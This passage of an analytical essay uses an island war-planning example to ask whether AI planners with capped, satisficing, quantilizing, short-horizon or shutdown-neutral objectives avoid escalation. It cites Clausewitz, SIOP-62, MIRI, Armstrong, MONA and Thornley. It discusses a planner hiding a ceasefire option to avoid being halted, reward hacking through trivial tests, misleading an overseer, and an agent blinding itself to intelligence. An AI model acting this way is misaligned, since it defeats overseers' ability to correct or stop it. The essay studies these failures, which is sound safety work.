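The argument that escalation is too costly holds only if the objective counts the costs, and a term labelled "cost" may cover just a few of them. Fearon sets aside one familiar explanation of war, in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. In Powell's version of this explanation, a faction that controls a state's income only while it is in office may choose a war that is bad for the state as a whole, if winning would improve its chances of staying in power by enough. An objective written for such a faction could include everything the faction cares about and still leave out most of the harm.

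In the bargaining model, harm to the enemy is an advantage. When A knows B's costs, b, and can make a final demand, it asks for p + b. If A finds a way to raise b from 0.1 to 0.2, its share rises from 0.7 to 0.8. A planner that used this model alone would therefore have reason to threaten cities and to acquire weapons that make the threat believable, even if it expected never to use them. The losses of enemy soldiers and of civilians on both sides restrain the planner only if the objective also subtracts them for their own sake. In the island example, with the island worth 500 and no nuclear term, mainland strikes beat local defence by 35 points. Subtracting 40 more points for harm to civilians near the bases would reverse the choice.

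Long-run consequences can count for or against escalation. A mainland strike may lead the enemy to rearm and try again ten years later, which a score that ends with the battle would miss. But peace has long-run costs too. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that it would then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Powell shows that this worry is coherent. Suppose two patient states each have to spend 12 percent of their combined resources every year to deter the other, while a war would destroy 20 percent of those resources. Deterrence costs 24 percent in total, so at least one of the states would rather fight. A planner that counted the cost of guarding the island for decades, but left out most of the effects of a wider war, might still recommend the attack,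 even though its objective would look better than the success-only planner's.

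## Do limited war aims remove the incentive?

Holding an island is a limited aim if the government wants nothing else from the war, because further success adds nothing once the island is held, whereas seizing as much territory as possible is an unlimited aim because there is nearly always more to seize. The argument for limited aims is that a planner soon runs out of things to gain by fighting harder, while the losses from fighting harder keep rising.

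### The most that escalation can add

Let V be the value to the government of holding the island instead of losing it, and let p be the chance that the current plan holds it. Before costs, the current plan is worth pV. A plan that was certain to succeed would be worth V, and no plan can do better than that. So no further step can add more than

V − pV = (1 − p)V.

In the island example, V is 100 and local defence has a 0.80 chance of success, so the cap on the gain from escalating is 20. Moving up to the mainland strikes adds 110 to the expected losses, 15 from the higher war cost and 95 from the greater risk of nuclear war. The planner can reject the strikes without estimating how well they would work, because the added losses exceed the cap. The disarming attack adds 795 to the expected losses, so it fails the same test.

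Staff officers can be too optimistic about a bold plan, but under the cap their optimism can't make the plan worth more than 20 points. But the cap depends on an honest estimate for the current plan. If the planner thought local defence had only a 0.30 chance of success, the cap would rise to 70. It falls as the current plan improves, so a government that is already winning has less reason to escalate.

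An open-ended aim has no such cap. Suppose the government also wants to weaken the enemy as far as possible, and gives the planner 50 points for every air base it destroys. If the mainland strikes would destroy three bases on average, the planner gains 150 points for the bases and 10 for the better chance of holding the island, which is more than the 110 it loses. Each further base adds another 50 points, until the enemy has none left.

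### How valuable the island would have to be

The cap can rule out a larger plan, but it can't show that one is worthwhile. The larger plan is worthwhile when the island's value exceeds the loss the plan adds divided by the chance of success it adds. At that value, the two plans score the same.

| Step up | Added chance of success | Added expected loss | Worth taking if the island is worth more than |
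|---|---|---|---|
| From negotiating to local defence | 0.20 | 13 | 65 |
| From local defence to mainland strikes | 0.10 | 110 | 1,100 |
| From mainland strikes to the disarming attack | 0.05 | 685 | 13,700 |

The disarming attack scores higher than local defence once the island is worth 5,300, but the mainland strikes score higher than both until the island is worth 13,700. The government counts a nuclear war as a loss of 5,000, so it would choose the disarming attack only if it valued the island at more than two and a half times that loss.

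These thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates of nuclear risk. If the mainland strikes carried a 0.005 chance of nuclear war instead of 0.02, they would add only 35 to the expected losses, and they would beat local defence once the island was worth 350. Nobody has enough data to tell those two probabilities apart with confidence.

Multiplying the island's value by 11 has the same effect on the ranking as dividing every loss by 11. A planner that correctly values the island at 100 will therefore choose the mainland strikes if it counts losses at less than an eleventh of their true size, and the disarming attack if it counts them at less than 1/137. Thorstad calls undercounting losses in this way catastrophic underweighting. He also describes "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so highly that a feasible amount of success would outweigh the disempowerment of humanity.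 Swamping requires an extreme value if the aim is limited, but a modest value is enough if the aim is open-ended. At 50 points a base, destroying 16 bases would by itself outweigh the losses from the disarming attack.

### Clausewitz on why wars stop short of extremes

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz made a related argument without numbers in *On War*, published in 1832 after his death. In the first chapter of Book I, he defines war as the use of force to compel an enemy to do our will. If nothing else interfered, he argues, war would tend to extremes of violence, aims and effort. A side that uses force without restraint gains an advantage over one that holds back, so the other has to follow. Neither side is safe until it has disarmed its opponent, since an undefeated enemy may still defeat it. And each side adjusts its effort to exceed what the enemy can resist, which leads the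 enemy to do the same. The point about disarming the enemy is close to step 3 of the escalation argument.

Clausewitz then explains why real wars usually fall short of this. A war doesn't break out between strangers, so each side can judge the other by what it is and does. A war also isn't decided by a single blow, so a side can make up for a weak first effort later and is less likely to stake everything at the start. The result isn't always final, since a defeated state may see its defeat as a passing misfortune that politics can later repair. Once governments no longer have to assume the worst, they estimate probabilities, and the political object (what they want from the war) again governs how much effort they make. In the next chapter Clausewitz concludes that when the effort exceeds the value of the political object, a government must give up the object and make peace.

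He also argues that the less a government demands, the less its enemy will do to refuse, and the less force the government will need. The cap leaves out this effect. If the enemy believed that the government wanted only the island, it might commit fewer ships. Local defence might then have a 0.85 chance of success, and the most that escalation could add would fall from 20 to 15. But the enemy would have to believe that the aim was limited, and governments at war have good reasons to doubt each other's promises.

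Clausewitz thought that effort depends on more than the political object. The same object can move one people and leave another indifferent, and a trifling quarrel between two states that already hate each other can cause a huge war. In the planner's terms, V may jump for reasons that have little to do with the island. Readers still disagree about the status of the extreme case. Bassford (2023), in *Clausewitz's Categories of War and the Supersession of 'Absolute War'*, blames most of the confusion on the state of the text published after Clausewitz's death, and some on flaws in the English translations, especially Howard and Paret's. On any reading, a government in Clausewitz's practical account compares effort with purpose, and a planner can do that only if effort lowers its score.

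### A limited aim with unlimited spending

This argument does not hold for the success-only planner. Its aim is limited and the cap still applies, so it can gain at most 0.20 by going beyond local defence. But it weighs no losses against that gain, so any gain is enough for it to escalate.

*Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk by the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, illustrates the problem with the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose Mickey had programmed the broom to score 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and to look for actions with a high expected score. Extra water earns nothing, but a broom that is 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full will still use any spare resources to become slightly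 surer, because the cauldron might leak, for example, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

The talk names two faults in the program. The program leaves out things that Mickey cares about, such as not flooding the workshop, for which the talk suggests a score of −10. It also maximizes an expected score, which turns a limited task into an open-ended one. Because the score is capped, repairing the first fault partly makes up for the second. Once the cauldron is 99.9 percent likely to be full, the broom can gain at most 0.001. If flooding is included in the score, adding a bucket that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of flooding the workshop lowers the expected score, so the broom leaves it alone. But the broom will keep doing anything that helps a little and harms nothing included in its score.

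Bostrom's version, in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), concerns an AI that manages a paperclip factory. If told to make at least a million paperclips, it has no reason to stop at a million, because it can never be certain that it has made enough. If told to make exactly a million, it stops production but can keep recounting the paperclips, inspecting them for defects, and building ever more computers to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. Each step makes success very slightly more likely, and the objective gives it no reason to save the resources. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a goal that penalizes plans with very wide effects.

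A war planner in the same position wouldn't stop when the enemy's fleet sailed home. Even if it thought the island had a 99.9 percent chance of being safe, it could still try to raise that chance by searching fishing boats for hidden troops, occupying the neighbouring islands to watch for a new landing, and seizing the enemy's ports to inspect them. It would soon stop if its objective also counted the downsides of these actions. If the island's safety is worth 100 points, removing the remaining 0.1 percent risk would gain only 0.1 points, and an armed search of foreign ports would lose far more than that.

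Bostrom's example also relies on an AI so powerful that nobody can resist it. Recounting paperclips doesn't put its goal at risk, but seizing a port could, by bringing the fleet back. A success-only planner that understood this would leave the port alone, because seizing it would lower the chance of holding the island. So the objection doesn't prove that such a planner always escalates.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, leaves open whether there are better ways to specify a limited goal. One reader suggested limiting the energy the AI may use. A government could do something similar by allowing the planner only the forces already on the island. The success-only planner would then defend locally, since it couldn't carry out the larger plans. But limiting forces doesn't reliably limit danger, because a single missile fired at the enemy's nuclear command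 post might start a nuclear war.

Limiting the planner's main aim may not be enough. MIRI warns that a system with a limited overall goal can contain subprocesses that maximize something else. A planner told only to hold the island might leave the choice of targets to a module trained to destroy as many radars as possible. Because that module's aim would be open-ended, it would keep finding targets after the island was safe.

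A government order to halt may not solve the problem because, according to MIRI, a system that expects a lower score after being shut down has reason to prevent the shutdown. A success-only planner might, for instance, leave a promising ceasefire off the list of options it shows to commanders. If obeying an order to stop also scored 1, the planner would instead have reason to provoke the order, since local defence scores only 0.80. MIRI also considers adjusting the scores so that the planner expects the same score whether or not the order comes. The planner then has no reason to influence the order, but it plans as if the order will never come, and it has no reason to keep open the channel through which the order would arrive.

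### Holding the island permanently

Governments usually want lasting security rather than control of a place for only a week, and a planner that scores each year separately may have no limit on what it can gain. Suppose the government has won the battle for the island, and the enemy's chance r of taking it in any later year depends on how the government won. The government then holds the island for (1 − r)/r full years on average. The table gives each plan 10 points for every year held and subtracts all the costs from before.

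| Plan | Yearly chance of losing the island | Chance of holding it for 50 years | Average years held | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend locally | 2% | 0.36 | 49 | 475 |
| Strike mainland bases | 1% | 0.61 | 99 | 865 |
| Attack to disarm the enemy | 0.5% | 0.78 | 199 | 1,180 |

The disarming attack now ranks first, even though the objective counts every cost and each year is worth only a tenth of the island's original value. Small reductions in yearly risk add up over a very long time, and nothing in the objective limits how many years count. (A deadline would.)

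The planner behaves differently if the government gives it a single score of 100 for holding the island throughout the 50 years. Local defence then has a 0.36 chance of success, so escalation can add at most 64 points. That is more than the 20 in the original example, but still far less than the 795 points of added losses from the disarming attack. An engineer could derive either objective from the same order to hold the island permanently, and the planner's choice of war would depend on which one the engineer used. A success-only planner ignores losses under either objective, and it has more to gain from escalating when the aim is permanent, because the disarming attack is 42 percentage points more likely than local defence to succeed over 50 years, compared with 15 in the battle itself.

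Clausewitz thought war was restrained partly because its results are not final. But if a planner is told to make the result final, that lack of finality encourages it to escalate, because its aim is unfinished as long as the enemy can recover.

Human governments have also let limited aims grow in this way. In June 1950 the United Nations Security Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the North's attack and restore "international peace and security in the area". By the start of October the UN forces had driven the North Korean army out of most of the South. They could have treated the war as won, but a hostile army remained across the border, and restoring peace in the area arguably required more than repelling the attack. The UN forces advanced into the North, and China entered the war within weeks.

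### Ranking victory above everything else

General Douglas MacArthur, whom President Truman had dismissed as commander of the UN forces, told the US Congress in 1951 that in war "there is no substitute for victory". Taken literally, this means comparing plans by their chance of victory first, and considering losses only when two plans have exactly the same chance. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

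A planner with this objective does count costs, and a reviewer would find casualties and nuclear war on its list of factors. But it uses costs only to break ties in the chance of success, and exact ties almost never happen when a computer estimates probabilities to several decimal places, so it almost always behaves like the success-only planner. The fifth option in the island example has a 0.951 chance of success and an even chance of nuclear war. If its war cost is the same as the disarming attack's, choosing it over that attack adds 1,750 to the expected losses and 0.001 to the chance of success. A planner that puts victory first would choose it whatever the island is worth, while one that weighed losses against success would need to value the island at 1.75 million, equivalent to the losses from 350 nuclear wars.

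A planner that puts avoiding nuclear war first is safer but just as rigid. It would choose negotiation, which has no chance of causing a nuclear war, over local defence, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance, even though local defence scores higher on the government's own values.

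## Would a planner told to settle for enough stop there?

A planner that satisfices accepts any plan that meets a set standard and doesn't look for a better one. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, named the practice in 1956. He thought people and firms lack the time, information and computing power to find the best option, so they search until they find one that will do. One of his examples is a house seller who sets a price each day, accepts an offer above it, and sets a new price if none arrives.

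Satisficing seems to remove the pressure towards extreme plans. Suppose the government requires a 0.75 chance of holding the island. Local defence has a 0.80 chance, which is enough. An attack across the theatre would raise the chance to 0.95, but even if step 4 of the escalation argument is true, and a larger plan almost always has something to add, the planner has no reason to choose the larger plan.

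### Choosing among the plans that pass

The standard can leave the planner with more than one acceptable plan. Three of the four island plans pass at 0.75, so the planner needs another rule to choose among them. It could take the plan with the lowest war cost, or pick at random.

| Required chance of success | Plans that pass | Cheapest plan that passes | Chance of nuclear war, cheapest plan | Chance of nuclear war, random pick |
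|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | All four | Negotiate | 0 | 4.3% |
| 0.75 | Local defence, mainland strikes, disarming attack | Defend locally | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.90 | Mainland strikes, disarming attack | Strike mainland bases | 2% | 8.5% |
| 0.95 | Disarming attack | Disarming attack | 15% | 15% |

When the standard is 0.75, the planner that takes the cheapest plan defends locally, while the one that picks at random from the plans that pass goes beyond local defence two times in three. At 0.90, both escalate, because only escalatory plans pass. A minister could therefore rule out every restrained plan while thinking he was asking for only a little more certainty.

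If the planner takes the first acceptable plan it finds, as Simon's searchers do, its choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. Software that drafted the boldest plans first would recommend the disarming attack at any standard in the table. Choosing the acceptable plan with the lowest war cost is safer, but only if that figure includes the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a staff officer adds a single missile strike on the enemy's command post, with a 0.85 chance of success, a war cost of 5 and a 0.30 chance of nuclear war. A planner that left out the nuclear risk would choose the strike, because it meets the 0.75 standard and has half the war cost of local defence.

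Small changes in an estimate can also have large effects. Suppose new intelligence lowers local defence's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.74. A planner that takes the cheapest plan with at least a 0.75 chance would switch to the mainland strikes, and the chance of nuclear war would rise twentyfold. A planner that weighed all the consequences would stay with local defence, which would still score 59, compared with 58 for negotiation and −35 for the strikes.

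Simon allowed for several standards at once, which helps more than either selection rule. If the government requires a 0.75 chance of success and a chance of nuclear war no higher than 0.005, only local defence passes, so the planner chooses it under either rule. But if the estimated chance of success for local defence then falls to 0.74, nothing passes. Simon's house seller would respond by lowering his price. The planner could lower its success standard to 0.70 and defend locally, or raise its limit on nuclear risk to 0.02 and strike the mainland. Its designers have to decide in advance which standard it should relax, or tell it to stop and report that no plan passes.

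Simon also expected people to raise their standards when acceptable options are easy to find. That would be a bad trait in a war planner, because a planner for a strong state would easily find acceptable plans and keep raising its standard until only the largest plans met it.

### Enough destruction in American nuclear planning

The American officers who wrote the country's first integrated nuclear war plan had to meet required levels of damage. SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, took effect in April 1961. Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, pieces together its rules from declassified documents, some of which censors had partly blacked out. The planners apparently needed a 90 percent probability of severely damaging Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces, and the same probability of destroying half the industrial floor space in the cities they targeted.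 They also needed at least a 75 percent chance that the required weapons would reach each release point.

The planners could have relied on these standards to decide when to stop. Yet a full first strike under the plan would have used more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whose research Burr cites, the strike would have killed an estimated 285 million people.

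Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose each weapon independently has a chance m of failing to destroy its target. Then n weapons all fail with probability mⁿ, and to reach a required probability S the planners need

mⁿ ≤ 1 − S.

The number of weapons therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − S). If each weapon has a 60 percent chance of success, a 70 percent standard takes two weapons per target, 90 percent takes three, 97 percent takes four and 99 percent takes six. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, similarly told Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, in February 1961 that lowering the 90 percent requirement to 70 percent would halve the force needed, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, said the planners had planned for 97 percent assurance on 202 of the targets, which he thought excessive.

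The standard also left out much of the harm, because it counted damage from blast but not from fire or radiation. It scored a weapon that missed its target as zero, although Burke pointed out that the misses would kill many people too. For a city like Nagasaki, which one 22-kiloton bomb had devastated in 1945, the criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons. The plan looked moderate by this standard, and a Defense Atomic Support Agency study concluded that the alert force, the part of the force ready for immediate launch, was "meeting but not excessively meeting" the required damage to industry.

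General George Decker, the army chief of staff, complained that SIOP-62 was based on the forces available for a first blow instead of on precise objectives. In the terms of the island example, the planners had a standard for success and a selection rule that used whatever weapons they had. The 75 percent figure was only a floor. A briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961) recorded that President Eisenhower had approved "a minimum" of 75 percent assurance. Eisenhower told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but by then he was about to leave office.

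McNamara later used the idea of a sufficient level to argue against buying more weapons. His criterion, "assured destruction", asked whether American forces could absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy enough of the Soviet Union to deter one. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, drawing on a book by two of his former analysts, puts "enough" at 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The analysts estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 percent of the population and destroy 59 percent of industry. With 200, the figures rose to 21 and 72 percent, and beyond that additional warheads added less and less. These estimates do not show how much destruction is needed to deter an attack. In a memorandum held by the National Security Archive, the Pentagon conceded that the question of how much was necessary "cannot be answered precisely" and then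 proposed a level that included 55 million deaths.

The criterion helped hold down the number of missiles. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara recommended keeping the Minuteman force at 1,000 in the 1968 budget. But 400 of those missiles were to be a new model that carried several warheads. The new model eventually carried three, which would give the 1,000 missiles a total of 1,800 warheads. He also wanted a margin in case the Soviet threat grew faster than expected. In his 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara said that 400 weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. The American alert forces alone carried more than 2,200.

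War plans changed much less than budgets. SIOP-63, the first plan revised under McNamara, was in place by late 1962, before assured destruction became the official yardstick. According to the National Security Archive (2018), it gave the president five options but still called for a 90 percent probability of severe damage, which meant several weapons on each high-priority target. One insider called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". Assured destruction then guided decisions about how many weapons to buy, while the targeting staff kept planning to use the weapons it had. Burr finds that the overall structure of the attack options did not fundamentally change until the late 1970s.

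### Can a satisficer become an optimizer?

Even a sensible standard may not last if the planner can change its own program. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, compares a satisficer with an optimizer, which he calls a maximizer. A maximizer with the same goal will do at least as well on average, so becoming one is an easy way for a satisficer to meet its standard, and the standard gives it no reason not to. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-written rules against this, we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers.

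BruceyB, a reader of the post, gave a game-show example that applies equally well to a war. The planner needs an overall 0.90 chance of success, and the weather is equally likely to be good or bad. In bad weather, its only plan has a 0.80 chance of success. In good weather, the first plan it finds has a 0.90 chance, and if it kept looking it would find one that is certain to succeed. A satisficer stops at the 0.90 plan, so its overall chance is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85, which is below the standard. A maximizer keeps looking and reaches (0.80 + 1.00)/2 = 0.90. Before it learns the weather, the satisficer can therefore meet its standard only by becoming a maximizer.

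Other readers correctly objected that a planner which can already meet its standard has no reason to change itself. But the argument shows that a satisficer is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer, so what it does depends on how it breaks ties. A planner that prefers whichever option takes fewer resources or changes less would leave its program alone in most cases, although not in the weather example.

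A planner that can't edit its own program may still call a search program that returns the highest-scoring plan it can find, and accept that plan because it meets the threshold. An army could make the same mistake when it buys software. If the contract asks for plans with at least a 0.90 chance of success, a tool that maximizes that chance will satisfy the contract.

Telling the planner never to let its estimate fall below the standard doesn't help much. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that such an agent might blind itself to new information once its estimate met the standard, since the estimate couldn't fall after that. A war planner with this instruction would have a reason to stop reading intelligence reports after its first forecast that was good enough.

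Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* argues against satisficing without assuming that the planner changes. It extends the swapping argument about optimal agents to any decision rule that is retargetable, which means that changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. The rule need not optimize. Choosing completely at random qualifies, as does choosing at random among the outcomes that pass a standard, but always making the same choice does not.

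In the island case, suppose local defence, the mainland strikes and the disarming attack score 10, 5 and 0 in some order, with all six orders equally likely. An optimizer escalates in four of the six, because local defence has the top score in only two. A satisficer that picks at random among plans scoring 5 or more always escalates in the two orders where local defence scores 0, and half the time in the other four, so it escalates two times in three, as often as the optimizer. If the satisficer instead takes the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, it escalates only in the two orders where local defence scores 0, or one time in three.

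In this count, the restraint comes from the planner's fixed preference for plans that use few resources, which halves the chance of escalation. The standard for "enough" alone leaves that chance unchanged. The count doesn't predict what a real planner will do.

### Sampling from plans that people would propose

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between copying people and optimizing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of plans, such as the officers of a planning staff. It ranks the plans by the objective and keeps the best-scoring fraction q, weighting each plan by how often the officers would propose it. It then picks one of those plans at random, using the same weights.

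The quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the officers to choose any given plan, because discarding the rest of the plans scales up the probabilities of those that remain by 1/q. Expected harm is the sum, over all plans, of each plan's probability times its harm. As long as harm is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore also at most 1/q times the officers'. With q = 0.1, that is at most ten times, and the limit holds even if nobody lists the harms in advance. If the officers' plans would start a nuclear war in one crisis out of 10,000, the quantilizer's would do so in at most one out of 1,000.

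Suppose that officers defending the island would propose negotiation 30 percent of the time, local defence 62 percent, mainland strikes 7 percent and the disarming attack 1 percent. The quantilizer ranks these proposals only by their chance of success. With q = 0.1, it keeps the top 10 percent, made up of all the proposals for the disarming attack and mainland strikes (8 percent) and some of those for local defence (2 percent). It then picks from these at random, so it chooses the disarming attack 10 percent of the time, mainland strikes 70 percent and local defence 20 percent. The last column of the table gives each method's score with all losses counted and the island worth 100.

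| Who chooses | Chance of success | Chance of nuclear war | Score with all costs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officers | 0.75 | 0.35% | 48 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.66% | 35 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.89 | 2.9% | −83 |
| Success-only optimizer | 0.95 | 15% | −715 |

The guarantee holds, since 2.9 percent is less than ten times 0.35 percent. The quantilizer is far less dangerous than the optimizer but more dangerous than the officers, and with q = 0.1 it escalates four times in five. A bound of ten times a small risk isn't very reassuring when the harm is a nuclear war. Quantilizing makes more sense when the officers' plans are very safe and a higher score on the objective matters a lot.

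The guarantee weakens when the planner makes many decisions. If it quantilizes three decisions separately at q = 0.1, it can be up to 1,000 times as likely as the officers to follow a particular disastrous sequence. Quantilizing over complete campaign plans avoids this, but then the planner must choose its responses before the war begins. The proof also assumes that a plan does the same harm whoever chooses it. That assumption could fail if an enemy learned that the planner favoured the boldest tenth of its officers' ideas. The enemy might then prepare to strike first, which would make even local defence more dangerous.

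Some existing software does something similar by accident. The simulated enemy in COA-Bench drew eight random plans and played the best, so it was at most eight times as likely to play any given plan as if it had drawn only one. That limits harm only if the plans come from a source that rarely proposes disasters. A language model trained to produce plans that score well is a poor substitute for the officers, because its training has already pushed it towards the objective.

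### Do language models keep to a target?

A commander could tell a language model to keep a quantity at a set level instead of maximizing it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested something close to this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one simulation, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. In another, it had to do this for two independent quantities. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps in each simulation and could see its past actions and their results. The model earned a point for every unit it added to a quantity, but if the quantity strayed more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.

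Both models mostly held a single target. With two targets, they repeatedly drove one quantity far beyond its target, often after tens of sensible steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added by 5 units almost every time it acted. By step 99 it was adding 325 units in a single step, and the quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target of 100. It gained 325 points for those units and lost more than 100,000 for the overshoot.

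The same thing happened in a task where a model divided ten units between two totals at each step and did best by keeping them balanced. Both models tended to put everything into one total. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions improved the results, but some runs still failed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, so these results don't show that the models had started to optimize. The steady increases in the GPT-4o mini run fit the copying explanation. The researchers found the failures by reading the logs and published no overall failure rates, so it is hard to say how common the runaway runs were. For a war planner, the cause may matter less than the fact that these models had trouble with two targets at once. A limit on nuclear risk protects the island only if the planner keeps to it while also pursuing a required chance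 of success.

Larger models did better in a related test. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups of identical models shared a fishery and passed if any fish remained after 12 simulated months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 passed. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and all the Llama models failed within a month or two, typically because they took more than 70 percent of the fish in the first harvest. Adding reasoning about what would happen if everyone acted the same way helped several of the weaker models last longer, but not the Llama 2 family. The fishery is an easier test than BioBlue's, since a group can pass without holding the stock at any particular level. GPT-4o mini failed at both, and neither study tested GPT-4o on the task with two targets.

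## Do time limits make a planner more restrained?

A planner that gets 10 points for each year its government holds the island chooses the disarming attack if all future years count. Adding a horizon, a point after which outcomes no longer count in the score, can change that choice. The table shows the scores of the same three plans at several horizons, with the same yearly risks and costs.

| Plan | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | No horizon |
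|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend locally | 75 | 297 | 410 | 475 |
| Strike mainland bases | −30 | 266 | 503 | 865 |
| Attack to disarm the enemy | −713 | −369 | −25 | 1,180 |

Local defence ranks first at any horizon up to 62 years. The mainland strikes rank first from 63 years, and the disarming attack only from about 350. Captured territory, new bases and a weakened enemy help only slowly, so a planner whose score stops early counts the losses taken to get them but few of the benefits.

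A longer horizon restrains the planner only if its objective includes the costs. Without them, a planner with a ten-year horizon still chooses the disarming attack, because it expects to hold the island for 9.7 of the ten years instead of 9.0.

Some of the mathematical results on power-seeking also depend on how much the agent values the future. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend Turner and colleagues' swapping argument to an agent in an unfamiliar situation that can shut down or carry on. They swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. The proof requires an agent that discounts the future only a little. Suppose being shut down is worth 0.5 per step, and another state is worth 1 per step but takes three extra, unrewarded steps to reach. An agent that values each step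 at w times the one before will make the journey only if w³ is more than 0.5, so w must be above about 0.79. A long campaign to disarm an enemy is similar, because the losses come first and the security comes later.

### Short-sighted training

A designer can also train a planner to look less far ahead. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, normally adds up present and future rewards, so the system learns to set up later gains. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead train each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can't base this estimate on the action's actual results. They prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control any state after the current one, whereas an ordinarily trained system has an incentive to control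 all of them.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that its code could easily pass, and the code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote much better code.

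A war planner could play a similar trick by recommending patrols likely to provoke an incident, so that the strikes it proposes next month look justified. Training with MONA would give the patrols no credit for the strikes unless the officers rating the patrols had seen the connection and approved.

This protection is incomplete. If the officers favour escalation, the planner will learn to favour it too. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Nor does the method prevent harmful single steps. A step lasts until the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a planner that writes a whole campaign in one go is taking a single step.

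MONA may also make a system less capable, since the system won't learn good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited. An army that buys a planner to find moves its own officers would miss might not accept that loss.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes of the same length, where the length is the time until somebody shuts the agent down. Such an agent picks the better of two campaigns that both end after five months, but it picks at random between a five-month campaign and a ten-month one, however good either one is. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will act as if it can't affect when it is shut down.

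Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows its operators to shut it down, it makes one paperclip and has a 0.1 chance of staying on to make two more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but has a 0.9 chance of staying on to make the other two. An ordinary maximizer resists, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 if the shutdown comes early, and 3 rather than 2 if it comes late, so it allows shutdown.

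A war planner built this way would have no reason to spend effort hiding a ceasefire offer that might end its own role. Under MIRI's proposal to adjust the scores, the planner acts as if the order to halt will never come. Thornley's agent avoids this weakness because it can consider the possibility of an early halt when choosing between plans.

But this design isn't a time limit, and it leaves a planner with reasons to escalate for long-run gains. Thornley wants his agents to make long-term investments. In one example, an agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. If the agent gives equal weight to an early and a late shutdown, taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. A war planner would seize an airfield for the same reason. Since Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, the agent can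 also use resources to avoid other kinds of harm. A planner whose computers were in range of enemy missiles would have a reason to attack the launchers.

Thornley's agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can either earn $1 honestly, which gives it a 99 percent chance of staying on to earn another $100, or steal $2, which cuts that chance to 1 percent. Working earns $100 on average, while stealing earns $3. The agent steals anyway, because stealing leaves it $1 richer whether the shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that its operators can shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. That is a good answer for theft, but retraining a war planner wouldn't undo a missile strike it had already launched.

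The evidence that this training works comes mostly from very simple systems. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that received lower rewards for repeatedly choosing outcomes of the same length. They learned to pursue goals while staying neutral about when they stopped, but only in small grid games.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this neutrality makes agents less useful. He describes a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins the longer game offers. This loss of usefulness is probably smaller for a war planner than for other systems, since most governments would rather decide for themselves how long a campaign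 lasts.

### A known last round

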